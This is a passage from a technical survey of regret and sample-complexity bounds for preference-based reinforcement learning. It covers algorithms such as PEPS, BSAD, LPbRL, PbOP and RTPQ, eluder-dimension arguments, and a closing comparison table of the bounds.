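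This analysis doesn't show whether so many comparisons are necessary. Xu and colleagues state a lower bound of order SA/ε², which is smaller than their best upper bound by a factor of H². They say it follows easily from a result for reward-based learning, but give no proof. A lower bound on episodes doesn't automatically apply to comparisons, since a learner can study the transitions without asking the judge anything. Pacchiano and colleagues also object that the work does not explicitly analyse the fundamental limit.

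These bounds look smaller than those in much of the literature partly because they use different units. To convert them to M states at each step and returns up to H, we replace S by MH and ε by ε/H. The lower bound then becomes H³MA/ε². *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of guarantees on the final policy, treats this dependence on states, actions and steps as standard for tabular problems. The upper bound on comparisons for PPS and fixed-accuracy PEPS becomes H⁵MA/ε².

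### Experiments

Xu and colleagues tested PEPS in two simulated environments. In a 4 × 4 grid, the agent moves right or down from one corner to the opposite corner, and three randomly chosen squares each give a reward of 1/3. The other environment has 20 states, four at each of five steps, with randomly generated transitions and rewards. They compared PEPS with the posterior-sampling method of Novoseller and colleagues and with Every Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), a 2013 method that uses preferences to estimate action values. Each experiment had 32 runs, and the plots cover budgets from 40 to 120 episodes.

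The simulated judge followed a logistic link and was either nearly error-free or very noisy. PEPS outperformed both baselines on average in both environments. With the nearly error-free judge, it almost always found the best policy in the grid environment. In the random environment, its lead was larger than two standard deviations. With the noisy judge, the results in the grid environment varied widely for all three methods.

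A further test made the judge noisier still by using a linear link with slope 0.01, and PEPS did no better than the baselines in the grid. This is unsurprising because the judge then prefers a path worth 1/3 more only 50.3% of the time. Detecting such a small advantage between two fixed paths takes about 166,000 comparisons, and 120 episodes allow at most 60.

The experiments provide little evidence about the bounds. They use about 100 episodes in an environment for which the theory requires tens of millions, and they replace EULER with the simpler Q-learning. The tested version compares trajectories from whatever state the agent reaches, instead of waiting for it to reach the target. Xu and colleagues tuned PEPS but ran the baselines with default settings, and the baselines were designed for low regret, not for finding a good final policy. In the random environment, the nearly error-free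 judge may violate the main assumption, so the good results there do not follow from the theorems.

### Larger batches and low regret

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) keeps the backward search but has the judge compare the average returns of two batches of trajectories, as in *Sign-SZPO*. In the paper's example, one action returns 10 with probability 0.1 and slightly less than 1 otherwise, while the other always returns 1. The first action is better on average, but with a perfect judge it wins only 10% of single comparisons, 34% with batches of four and 52% with batches of seven. In experiments on this example, the algorithm settled on the worse action with batches of two or four and found the better one with large batches.

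Their algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), stops comparing actions at a given step once it has identified the best action in every state at that step. It finds the exact best policy with high probability, but the number of episodes it needs grows with 1/(Δ²p²). Here Δ is the smallest gap in value between the best action and any other, and p is the highest probability with which any policy reaches the hardest-to-reach state. If p is 0.01, the factor 1/p² is 10,000. PEPS, by contrast, can ignore states that are hard enough to reach. BSAD also requires the learner to choose a batch size large enough for Δ, which is unknown.

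Zhang and colleagues show that regret grows only as log T in a fixed environment if BSAD explores until its chance of error is at most 1/T and then plays the policy it has found. PEPS guarantees only a policy within ε of the best, so the same approach gives regret of order T^(2/3) under the full-budget rule and T^(3/4) under the fixed-accuracy rule. Xu and colleagues leave to future work both finite-time regret bounds and environments with too many states to run a separate bandit algorithm at each one.

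In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025) study a different protocol, in which the learner selects a pair of actions at each visited state and immediately sees which one the judge prefers. The pair also affects the next state, as when the items a website shows influence what a user looks for next, and this can make learning harder. Preferences may change arbitrarily between episodes, and each action's score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival.

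When the transitions are known and there are S states in total, with K actions to compare at each, the best achievable regret over T episodes of H steps is of order (H³SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) for large T, up to logarithmic factors. If the pair of actions compared did not affect the next state, this would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), or half as large for H = 8. Tsuchiya and colleagues construct a hard case in which the comparisons that reveal the best action also lead to worse states for the rest of the episode. Unknown transitions add only lower-order terms to their upper bound.

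## How does an optimistic algorithm reach square-root regret?

A learner can reach regret of order √T by estimating the judge's reward function and keeping track of how wrong the estimate could be. Pacchiano and colleagues' LPbRL algorithm does this, assuming that returns are linear in known features. It builds on Maximum-Informative-Pair, a bandit algorithm that *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gopalan, 2020) introduced for comparing single items. Both algorithms keep every option that could still be the best, then compare the two remaining options whose difference is most uncertain.

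### Fitting the judge's weights

LPbRL describes each trajectory τ by d known numbers, its feature vector φ(τ). The return is a weighted sum of these numbers, r(τ) = w⋆·φ(τ), and the learner has to find the weights w⋆. It knows that w⋆ has length at most W and that every feature vector has length at most B, so returns lie between −WB and WB. In a tabular problem with S states and A actions, the features can simply count visits to each state-action pair, which gives d = SA. (Pacchiano and colleagues write S for the bound W, so the S in their first regret bound is not the number of states.)

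The judge's answer depends on the difference x = φ(τ) − φ(τ′) between the two trajectories. Under the logistic link, the first trajectory wins with probability σ(w⋆·x). Before each round, LPbRL fits the weights by maximum likelihood, choosing the w that maximises

Σ [o log σ(w·x) + (1 − o) log(1 − σ(w·x))] − (λ/2)‖w‖².

The sum runs over past rounds, and o is 1 if the judge preferred the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. The last term keeps the weights finite even if the judge has given the same answer every time. At the maximum,

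Σ o x = Σ σ(w·x) x + λw,

so, apart from the small term λw, the fitted model predicts as many wins along each feature as the judge reported. For example, suppose there is one feature, x = 1 in 100 comparisons, and the first trajectory won 62 of them. The fitted weight is then about ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49.

The accuracy of the fit depends on which differences the judge has seen. The data matrix V = (λ/α)I + Σ x xᵀ records them. For a direction z, the width √(zᵀV⁻¹z) is small if many past pairs differed along z. In the one-feature example, a difference of 1 has a width of about 0.1. LPbRL's confidence set is an ellipsoid around an estimate wₜ, containing all weights w with

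√((w − wₜ)ᵀV(w − wₜ)) ≤ 2βₜ/α.

With λ = 4αB², the radius uses βₜ = 2BW√α + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + t/d)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains w⋆ in every round. The slope α must cover every return difference that weights of length up to W could produce. These differences can be as large as 2WB, but the paper's printed definition covers them only up to WB.

This confidence set comes from *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Faury, Abeille and colleagues, 2020). Let g(w) be the right-hand side of the equation above. The judge's random errors, together with the λ term, make g(w⋆) differ from Σ o x, and a concentration inequality bounds that difference by βₜ. Because the link has slope at least α, an error of βₜ in g corresponds to an error of at most βₜ/α in the weights. This step works only for weights of length at most W, and the maximum-likelihood estimate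 may be longer. LPbRL therefore replaces the estimate with wₜ, the weights within this limit whose g-value is closest to the estimate's. This at most doubles the error, which gives the factor of 2.

βₜ grows as √d because the weights can be wrong in d independent directions (general function classes need another measure in place of d). The factor 1/α can be far larger, since it grows exponentially with the range of returns.

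Finding wₜ is a non-convex problem and may be intractable. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study a learner that receives one success-or-failure label per trajectory, and they avoid this problem by using the maximum-likelihood estimate directly. However, their confidence radius is of order d³ instead of √d, which contributes d^3.5·√(T/α) to their regret over T episodes. *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) gives a more practical confidence set, which contains all weights whose log-loss is within a threshold of the minimum. The set is convex because the log-loss is convex, and standard optimisation methods can compute its centre.

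### Choosing two policies

If the learner knows the transitions, it can compute φ(π), the average feature vector of the trajectories that policy π produces. The policy's value is w⋆·φ(π). For two policies, let u(π, π′) be the width of φ(π) − φ(π′), measured with a second data matrix V̄ that contains the expected feature differences of past pairs. LPbRL keeps π if, for every rival π′,

wₜ·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) + cₜu(π, π′) ≥ 0.

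cₜ converts a width into a bound on the error in the estimated value difference. A policy stays unless some rival's estimated value exceeds its own by more than this bound. The rule is optimistic because it compares each policy with each rival under the plausible weights that most favour that policy. LPbRL then plays the pair of surviving policies with the largest u.

Suppose a delivery robot can choose among four policies, each described by two features, the share of parcels delivered and the share of the route spent on the pavement. The estimated weights are (0.6, 0.2), and V̄ is diagonal with entries 400 and 25, because past comparisons revealed much more about deliveries. A feature difference (z₁, z₂) has width √((z₁/20)² + (z₂/5)²). Let cₜ = 2.

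| Policy | Expected features | Estimated value | Estimated difference from A | Possible error, 2u | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.5) | 0.64 | – | – | kept |
| B | (0.2, 0.5) | 0.22 | −0.42 | 0.07 | eliminated |
| C | (0.8, 0.0) | 0.48 | −0.16 | 0.20 | kept |
| D | (0.7, 0.9) | 0.60 | −0.04 | 0.16 | kept |

Policy B differs from A only in deliveries, whose weight the learner already knows well, so it can rule out B. C and D remain candidates because the weight on the pavement could be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.6. C would be best at −0.2, and D would be best at 0.6.

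The widths of the remaining pairs are 0.100 for A and C, 0.081 for A and D, and 0.180 for C and D. LPbRL plays C against D, even though A has the highest estimated value. If the estimated weights are correct, this adds 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 to the regret. Playing A against itself would add no regret but would reveal little about the pavement. After the round, the entry 25 in V̄ becomes 25.81, and the width for C and D falls to 0.177.

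A more direct form of optimism fails here. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (2020) gives an algorithm that picks the arm and the plausible weights that together give the highest chance of success. If a learner treated each pair of policies as one arm and a win for the first policy as success, it would look for the most one-sided contest, which in the example is D against B. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that such a learner settles on playing the best policy against the worst, so its regret grows linearly.

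### From widths to regret

The proof first shows that the best policy π⋆ is never eliminated. Its true value is at least that of any other policy, and the estimated difference is off by at most cₜu, so the estimate plus cₜu cannot be negative.

Next, let uₜ be the width of the pair played in round t. For the first policy played, πₜ,

V⋆ − V(πₜ) ≤ wₜ·(φ(π⋆) − φ(πₜ)) + cₜu(π⋆, πₜ) ≤ 2cₜu(π⋆, πₜ) ≤ 2cₜuₜ.

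The first inequality allows for the estimation error. The second holds because πₜ was not eliminated by π⋆, so its estimated value is at most cₜu(π⋆, πₜ) below that of π⋆. The third holds because π⋆ was also available, and LPbRL chose the pair with the largest u. The same bound applies to the other policy, so the round adds at most 4cₜuₜ to the regret. For the robot, that is 4 × 2 × 0.18 = 1.44, about seven times the 0.20 it loses if the estimate is correct.

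It remains to add up the widths. Each round multiplies the determinant of V̄ by 1 + uₜ². The determinant starts at (4B²)^d and can reach at most (4B²(1 + T/d))^d after T rounds, because feature differences have length at most 2B. Taking logarithms gives

Σ log(1 + uₜ²) ≤ d log(1 + T/d).

No uₜ exceeds 1, so Σ uₜ² is at most 2d log(1 + T/d). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ uₜ is then at most √(2dT log(1 + T/d)). With d = 10, the widths over a million rounds add up to at most about 15,200, an average of 0.015 per round. Multiplying by 4c_T gives

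Reg(T) ≤ 4c_T√(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

Since c_T is itself of order √d, the regret grows as d√T, up to logarithms.

### Observed and expected features

LPbRL needs two data matrices because it chooses policies but the judge compares trajectories. The confidence set for the weights depends on V, which contains the differences between the trajectories the judge saw. The sum of widths depends on V̄, which contains the expected differences between the policies. Saha and Gopalan need only one matrix because in their problem the learner chooses the same items that the judge compares.

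On average, observed trajectories carry at least as much information as their expected features, since even two runs of the same policy may differ. But an unlucky learner may get less. Suppose two policies differ only in a feature that one of them produces in 1% of episodes. Over 100 rounds, V̄ gains 100 × 0.01² = 0.01 for that feature. V gains 1 on average, but there is a 37% chance that the feature never appears and V gains nothing.

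Pacchiano and colleagues prove that, with high probability, for every direction z,

zᵀV̄z ≤ 2zᵀVz + 84B²d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)‖z‖².

For one fixed direction, this follows from a concentration inequality for sums whose variance is at most a multiple of their mean. To cover all directions, the proof checks a grid of about (1 + 2T)^d points on the unit sphere, which produces the factor d. The result allows the learner to use the confidence set for the weights when comparing policies, with

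cₜ = 4βₜ/α + 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)).

The second term is the allowance for bad luck in the observed trajectories.

### How close is the bound to the limit?

Theorem 1 of the paper differs from the regret bound above in two ways. The paper halves the regret, and it uses 2βₜ/α in cₜ, although its proof that the best policy survives needs 4βₜ/α. Using 4βₜ/α instead at most doubles the bound. Up to logarithms, the regret is of order d√T/α, and it depends on the number of states or actions only through d.

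The abstract gives the regret as order WHd√T, which treats α as a constant and lets the length of the feature vectors grow with H. According to a remark after the theorem, the regret grows only as √(1/α), but the remark leaves out the largest part of βₜ/α. For ordinary logistic bandits, Faury and colleagues removed 1/α from the √T term, leaving it in a term that grows only as log²T.

The constants in the regret bound are large. With d = 10, W = B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the slope α is 0.105. Returns lie between −1 and 1, so each round adds at most 4 to the regret, and the bound improves on the trivial limit of 4T only after nearly half a billion rounds. It is therefore useful for understanding how regret grows with T, but of little use for predicting regret over the first million rounds.

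A simple example explains the worst-case limit of order d√T mentioned earlier. Suppose each policy sets each of d features to 1 or −1, and each feature has an unknown weight of either 1/√T or −1/√T. Two trajectories differ by at most 2 in any feature, so changing the sign of one weight changes their return difference by at most 4/√T. The logistic link has slope at most 1/4, so the win probability changes by at most 1/√T. Detecting such a change takes on the order of T comparisons, so the learner gets each sign wrong with a probability that does not shrink as T grows. Each wrong sign lowers a policy's return by 2/√T in every round. Over d features and T rounds, the total loss is of order d√T. This limit has no factor of 1/α, so LPbRL matches it only in d and T.

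A learner can do better when it has few options. Saha and Gopalan prove a lower bound of order √(dT) for a finite set of arms, and their second algorithm achieves √(dT log K) with K arms. This rate is consistent with the example above, which has 2^d policies, so log K is proportional to d and √(dT log K) is again of order d√T.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) describes a later refinement of the d√T bound for linear dueling bandits. Di and colleagues (2023) replaced T with the sum of the variances of the judge's answers, which improves the bound when answers are predictable. Under the logistic link, this improvement shrinks as the algorithm learns, because a comparison between two nearly optimal options is close to a coin flip, which has the highest possible variance.

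### Learning the transitions as well

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the learner can't compute φ(π). There are S states, and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. The learner estimates the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a as the share of past visits to (s, a) that led to s′. It then uses this empirical model to compute an estimate φ̂ₜ(π) for each policy.

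Chatterji and colleagues supply the bound on the resulting error. After N visits to a state-action pair, its bonus is

min{2η, 4η√((H log(SA) + log(6 log N/δ))/N)},

where η is the largest absolute value of the trajectory score being averaged. LPbRL mostly uses η = 2WB. Adding the bonuses along a trajectory, and averaging over the trajectories that π produces in the empirical model, gives an error bound bₜ(π) for the policy's expected score.

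The proof replaces the true transitions with the estimated ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the expected score by the error in a single average over next states, and that error shrinks as 1/√N. Because the score may depend on the whole history, the inequality has to hold for up to (SA)^H histories, which is why the bonus contains H log(SA). With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps, W = B = 1 and δ = 0.05, a state-action pair still has a bonus of about 0.38 after 10,000 visits.

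LPbRL now keeps more policies, because a policy may look poor only as a result of errors in the model. A policy π survives if, for every π′,

wₜ·(φ̂ₜ(π) − φ̂ₜ(π′)) + γₜû(π, π′) + bₜ(π) + bₜ(π′) ≥ 0.

Here û is the width computed from estimated features. The multiplier γₜ is larger than cₜ because past feature differences in the data matrix also contain model errors. This multiplier includes the square root of the sum of squared error bounds from past rounds. Squared bonuses shrink as 1/N, so that sum grows only logarithmically with T.

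LPbRL plays the pair of surviving policies that maximises γₜû(π, π′) + 2bₜ(π) + 2bₜ(π′). The first term favours pairs that could reveal more about the judge's weights, and the other two favour policies that visit unfamiliar states. Every episode improves the transition estimates, whatever the judge answers, but the answer gives information only about features in which the two trajectories differ. If both trajectories deliver every parcel, the answer reveals nothing about how much the judge values deliveries, but the learner still observes two sets of transitions. If a policy visits states the learner has rarely seen, LPbRL may play that policy twice, even though this makes û zero.

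### Which bound does the paper prove?

The abstract and Theorem 2 of the paper give different bounds for unknown transitions. The table leaves out constants and logarithms and treats W and B as constants. The small case has H = 5, S = 10, A = 2 and d = 10, with 1/α taken as 1.

| Setting | Order of the regret | Small case |
|---|---|---|
| Known transitions | d√T/α | 10√T |
| Unknown transitions, abstract | d√T + (H² + S)√(dT) + √(SAHT) | 131√T |
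| Unknown transitions, Theorem 2 | d√T/α + H²√(SAdT) + H^1.5·S√(AdT) | 864√T |

The proof in the appendix supports Theorem 2. It multiplies γ_T by √(dT), and γ_T contains terms of order H²√(SA) and H^1.5·S√A. The abstract omits the factors √(SA) and H^1.5·√A, although nothing in the proof removes them. Pacchiano and colleagues kept the same formula in the abstract of the 2023 conference version.

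The appendix has two gaps of its own. First, its error bound must hold for all policies at once, but it counts only the A^S deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone. LPbRL also allows policies that depend on the history. Second, the bound must hold for every possible error in the weights, which puts a term of order d inside the bonus. The final formula absorbs this term into a logarithm. Writing it out adds dH^1.5·√(SAT) to the regret bound, which is the largest of the transition terms when d exceeds both H and S.

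A standard inequality closes both gaps by showing that, with high probability, the absolute errors in the estimated next-state probabilities at a state-action pair sum to at most order √(S/N), ignoring logarithms. This error bound holds for every policy, history and set of weights at once. With bonuses of that size, the same proof gives a bound of at most the order of the one in Theorem 2.

The factor 1/α appears only in the first term, because the learner sees the states directly rather than inferring them from the judge's answers. The other terms seem larger than necessary. In the setting with success labels, the main transition terms of Chatterji and colleagues are of order H^1.5·√(SAT) and HS√(AT), smaller by a factor of √(dH), or about 7 in the small case. Part of the difference arises because LPbRL's analysis also includes model errors in the width for the weights, which multiplies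 those errors by √d.

### When the return depends on the whole history

These regret bounds also cover judges who score a trajectory as a whole. The best policy may then need memory, which makes planning much harder even when the weights and transitions are known. With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and a fixed starting state, the agent may have to choose an action after any of 168,421 possible histories, and this number grows exponentially with the number of steps H. Sometimes a small memory is enough. In the earlier example of the kitchen and the hall, the robot only has to remember which of the two rooms it has visited, so the planner can pair each state with one of four memory values instead of tracking the full history.

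Planning is easier if the features are sums over steps, φ(τ) = Σ φ(sₕ, aₕ). The return is then a sum of per-step rewards, and some optimal policy depends only on the current state and step. Dynamic programming finds such a policy in about HS²A operations, or 1,000 in the small case.

Additive features don't help as much in the setting of Chatterji and colleagues, because the agent maximises the probability of success, which is the logistic function of the total score. Near the end of an episode, the better of a safe and a risky action can depend on the score so far, so the agent has to keep track of it. Chatterji and colleagues prove that efficient approximate planning is possible if the features are additive and the agent can explore every feature direction well enough, but their regret bound then grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

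LPbRL maximises the expected score itself, so it avoids this problem when the features are additive. But it also has to find the pair of policies with the largest width. The width is not a sum of rewards over steps, so ordinary dynamic programming can't find this pair even with additive features.

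## What replaces counting states when there are too many to count?

LPbRL's bound for unknown transitions grows with the number of states S, because the learner estimates next-state probabilities separately for each state and action. A robot with a camera almost never sees the same image twice, so this bound is useless for it. To learn anything about new states, the learner has to assume that they resemble old ones. The usual assumption is that the true transition probabilities and the judge's preferences belong to known classes of functions. Regret then depends on the size of these classes.

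Prediction can be easy in a function class where exploration is hard. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) gives an example with n items, one worth 1 and the others 0. A learner that always predicts 0 for a random item is wrong only once in n times on average. But it has to try about half of the items on average to find the valuable one, because each failure rules out only one candidate. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of how hard prediction is, is 1 for this class however large n is. The eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced to measure how hard exploration is, is n.

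### The eluder dimension

Let F be a class of functions. For preferences, each input x is a pair of trajectories, and f(x) is the probability that the first one wins. An input x is ε-dependent on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if every two functions f and g in F with

√(Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))²) ≤ ε

also satisfy f(x) − g(x) ≤ ε. Otherwise x is ε-independent of them, which means that two functions can nearly agree on all the earlier inputs and still differ by more than ε on x. The ε-eluder dimension of F is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every input is ε′-independent of the inputs before it.

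The simplest linear class has one feature, f(x) = wx, with w and x between −1 and 1. Its eluder dimension at ε = 0.1 is exactly 10. Two weights differ by at most 2, so the first input must be larger than 0.05 in absolute value for their predictions to differ by more than 0.1. After that, two weights that nearly agree on the earlier inputs can differ by at most 0.1/√(Σxᵢ²), so a new input is independent only if its square exceeds the sum of all the earlier squares. The smallest possible squares are just above 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01, and they keep doubling. The tenth is 0.64, and the eleventh would be 1.28, which exceeds the maximum of 1. For ε = 0.01, the same calculation gives 17.

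With d features, the sequence can go through each feature in turn, so ten features give at least 100 for ε = 0.1. For an upper bound, Russo and Van Roy use a determinant argument like the one for LPbRL. Each independent input multiplies the determinant of a data matrix by at least 3/2, but the limited length of the feature vectors keeps the determinant from growing that fast for long. If weights have length at most W and features length at most B, a sequence of k independent inputs must satisfy

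(3/2)^(k/d) ≤ 1 + (2WB/ε)² · k/d.

The left side grows exponentially in k/d and the right side only linearly, so k is at most of order d log(WB/ε). With ten features, W = B = 1 and ε = 0.1, k is at most 224.

A link function can make the class much larger. For functions of the form σ(w·x), Russo and Van Roy's bound grows by a factor of r², where r is the ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. For the logistic link, r = 1/(4α), so r² is about 1.6 when returns lie between 0 and 1, and about 1,400 when they lie between 0 and 5.

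In tabular problems, the eluder dimension of a class of functions of state and action is at most SA, according to *Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation* (2020). For quadratic functions of d features, it is of order d² log(1/ε). But even a simple class can have an eluder dimension that is exponential in the number of inputs. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the example of a single ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Bounds that depend on the eluder dimension are therefore of little use for deep networks. However, a different algorithm does better on the ReLU class, so a large eluder dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard.

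Wu and Sun use a version of the definition that adds up absolute differences instead of taking the root of the summed squares. This sum is never smaller than the root, so fewer pairs of functions count as nearly agreeing, and the dimension stays the same or shrinks.

### How many rounds can be surprising?

Suppose the learner fits a function to past data by least squares. It then keeps every function in the class whose squared differences from the fit, summed over past inputs, are at most β. The width at an input is the largest disagreement between two of the remaining functions. If the true function is among them, the error of the fit is at most the width. Call a round surprising if its width exceeds ε. Russo and Van Roy prove that the number of surprising rounds is at most

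(4β/ε² + 1) · D,

where D is the ε-eluder dimension.

The proof starts with two remaining functions that differ by more than ε on the current input. If this input is ε-dependent on a group of earlier inputs, the squared differences between the two functions over that group add up to more than ε². But both functions are close to the fit, so their squared differences over all earlier inputs add up to at most 4β. The current input is therefore ε-dependent on fewer than 4β/ε² disjoint groups.

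We now set up about 4β/ε² empty groups and go through the surprising rounds in order, placing each input in a group it is independent of. By the definition of the eluder dimension, each group can hold at most D inputs. If there were more surprising rounds than the bound allows, some input would depend on every group, which the first step rules out.

With D = 10 and β = 20, at most 80,010 rounds can have a width above 0.1, however long the learner continues. Counting the rounds above every possible threshold gives a bound on the sum of widths. For functions with values between 0 and 1, it is at most

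1 + D + 4√(DβT),

with D measured at ε = 1/T. In the example, that is 11 + 57√T.

β must be of order log N, up to smaller terms, to keep the true function in the set with high probability. Here N is the covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class closely. The sum of widths is therefore of order √(D·T·log N), where log N accounts for overfitting and D for exploration. In a linear class, D and log N are both of order d up to logarithms, which gives d√T, as in LPbRL's analysis.

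### Optimistic planning without a reward function

Chen and colleagues used the eluder dimension to give the first regret bound for trajectory comparisons with general function classes. They require only that the judge's win probabilities f(τ, τ′) belong to a known class in which f(τ, τ′) + f(τ′, τ) = 1, and they don't assume a reward function. Their bound is on the preference regret defined earlier, whose benchmark policy always exists in finite problems if policies may be random and use memory.

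Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP) fits the preference function to the judge's answers by least squares and keeps a confidence set around the fit. Learning the transitions is harder, because with a huge number of states the learner can't estimate the probability of each next state, so PbOP uses value-targeted regression. The learner chooses a function v that assigns each state a number between 0 and 1, then fits the transition model to predict the average of v over next states.

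In ordinary reinforcement learning, Alex Ayoub and colleagues used the current estimate of the value function as v, so that the model becomes accurate where errors would affect the return. PbOP has no rewards from which to compute values, so for each state and action it chooses the v for which the remaining transition models' predictions differ most. Suppose one model gives a robot a 30% chance of getting through a door and another gives it an 80% chance. If v is 1 for states behind the door and 0 elsewhere, the predictions differ by 0.5, and the robot's next attempt is evidence for one model or the other. The largest difference over all choices of v equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of next states.

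A policy π remains a candidate if, for every rival π′,

E[f̂(τ, τ′) + b(τ, τ′) + m(τ) + m(τ′)] ≥ 1/2.

The average is over trajectories of π and π′ in the fitted transition model, f̂ is the fitted preference function, b is its width, and m adds up the disagreements between transition models along a trajectory. Like LPbRL, PbOP then plays the most uncertain pair of candidates, which here is the pair with the largest expected b(τ, τ′) + m(τ) + m(τ′).

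The regret proof resembles LPbRL's. With high probability the best policy remains a candidate, and each round adds at most four times the expected uncertainty of the pair played. (The printed proof has a factor of two, but it adds up four such terms.) The eluder argument bounds the total:

Reg(T) is of order √(D₁·T·log N₁) + √(D₂·H·T·log N₂),

where D₁ and N₁ describe the preference class, and D₂ and N₂ the transition class. H appears only in the second term because each trajectory contains H transitions, while the judge gives one answer per pair.

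The printed proof also bounds m(τ) by 1, although m(τ) is a sum of H terms, and it does not account for PbOP updating its model only between episodes. Correcting both errors adds terms of order H·D₂ and H log(1/δ), which do not grow as √T.

For linear classes the bound becomes d₁√T + d₂√(HT), up to logarithms. Here d₁ is the number of features describing a pair of trajectories, and the transitions are a linear mixture, meaning a weighted combination of d₂ known models with unknown weights. For example, a robot might have simulators for carpet and ice, and move on a floor that behaves like an unknown mixture of the two. With d₁ = d₂ = 10 and H = 100, the bound is about 110√T for any number of states.

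Chen and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (d₁ + d₂)√T by turning a problem with one success-or-failure label per episode into a comparison problem. In each pair of episodes, the successful one wins, and a coin flip decides if the labels match. If the success probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the first trajectory wins with probability (1 + p₁ − p₂)/2, as under the linear link. A learner with low regret from comparisons would therefore also have low regret from labels, so the known lower bounds for labels carry over to comparisons. The transition term in the upper bound is larger by a factor of √H. Chen and colleagues conjecture that a finer analysis using the variance of the predictions could remove this factor.

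Extra answers from the judge reduce only the preference term. If the learner runs n trajectories per round and the judge compares every pair, that term shrinks as 1/√n for the same total number of episodes. Shi and colleagues find the same effect when M judges compare the same two trajectories, with an additional term for the judges' imperfections. In the example with H = 100, four judges would reduce 110√T only to about 105√T, because more judges provide no more information about the transitions.

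PbOP must search over all policies that use memory, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is computationally inefficient. Its guarantee also covers only preference regret. Under the linear link with returns between 0 and 1, score regret is exactly twice preference regret, but under the logistic link the two can conflict, as in the earlier example of the safe and risky policies.

### Learning values in linear MDPs

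PbOP's analysis does not cover linear MDPs well. In a linear MDP, the probability of moving to state s′ is φ(s, a)·μ(s′), where φ(s, a) is a known list of d features and μ(s′) is an unknown vector. Each next state has its own μ(s′), so the number of unknowns grows with the number of states, and so does log N₂.

Reward-based algorithms avoid this problem by learning a Q-function, which gives the expected return from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards. In a linear MDP, the Q-function has only d unknown weights at each step. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021) measures how hard this learning is, using Bellman errors, the gaps between a state's estimated value and the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. A learner that sees only trajectory comparisons cannot calculate these gaps, because it never observes the reward for a step.

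*Rethinking the Hardness of PbRL* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, ICML 2026) extends Q-learning to this setting with an algorithm called Recursive Trajectory-based Preference Q-Learning (RTPQ). The paper analyses RTPQ using a new measure, the Dual Episodic Eluder Dimension (DEED). "Episodic" refers to feedback on whole trajectories and "dual" to the comparison of two of them. In linear MDPs, the DEED is of order dH.

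The calculation for linear classes suggests why. If each of the H steps has its own d reward weights, the difference between two returns is a linear function with dH unknown weights. The class of such functions has eluder dimension of order dH, up to a logarithmic factor.

For linear MDPs, RTPQ's regret is of order

dH√T · max(H^1.5, 1/α),

up to logarithms. (Mao and colleagues write κ, which they call a problem-dependent constant. The formula here takes it to be the minimum slope.) They also report that their framework recovers the best known bounds for dueling bandits and for learning from a numerical outcome at the end of each episode.

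With a reward at every step and returns up to H, the best possible regret in linear MDPs is of order d√(H³T). Jiafan He and colleagues matched this rate with an efficient algorithm in 2023. RTPQ's bound has the same dependence on d and T, so the remaining differences are in H and α. Their size depends on the scale of the returns. Take H = 10 and the logistic link:

- If returns lie between 0 and 1, 1/α is about 5 and H^1.5 is about 32, so RTPQ's bound is about 316d√T. The reward-based rate at this scale is d√(HT), or 3.2d√T, which is smaller by a factor of H² = 100.
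- If returns lie between 0 and 10, 1/α is about 22,000 and RTPQ's bound is about 220,000d√T. The reward-based rate is 32d√T, smaller by a factor of about 7,000.

Mao and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is not fundamentally less efficient than learning from rewards. That is true of the dependence on d and T in linear MDPs, but comparing two upper bounds doesn't show whether the extra factors of H and 1/α are necessary. The conclusion also requires a small DEED. In some MDPs, learning from feedback on whole trajectories takes exponentially more episodes than learning from a reward at every step.

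*Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao, 2026) studies function classes defined by a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that can correspond to infinitely many features. It proves that regret grows more slowly than T when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model.

### The bounds in common notation

The table leaves out constants and logarithms. In LPbRL's rows, the bounds on weights and features count as constants. PbOP's regret is measured in win probabilities.

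| Algorithm | Assumption on preferences | Transitions | Order of regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPbRL | Logistic link, returns linear in d features | Known | d√T/α | Intractable in general |
| LPbRL | Same | Unknown, S states | d√T/α + H²√(SAdT) + H^1.5·S√(AdT) | Intractable in general |
| PbOP | Win probabilities in a known class | In a known class | √(D₁T log N₁) + √(D₂HT log N₂) | Inefficient |
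| PbOP | Win probabilities linear in d₁ features | Linear mixture of d₂ models | d₁√T + d₂√(HT) | Inefficient |
| RTPQ | Link applied to returns | Linear MDP | dH√T·max(H^1.5, 1/α) | "Provably efficient" |
| Reward-based learning | None; rewards observed, returns up to H | Linear MDP | d√(H³T) | Polynomial time |

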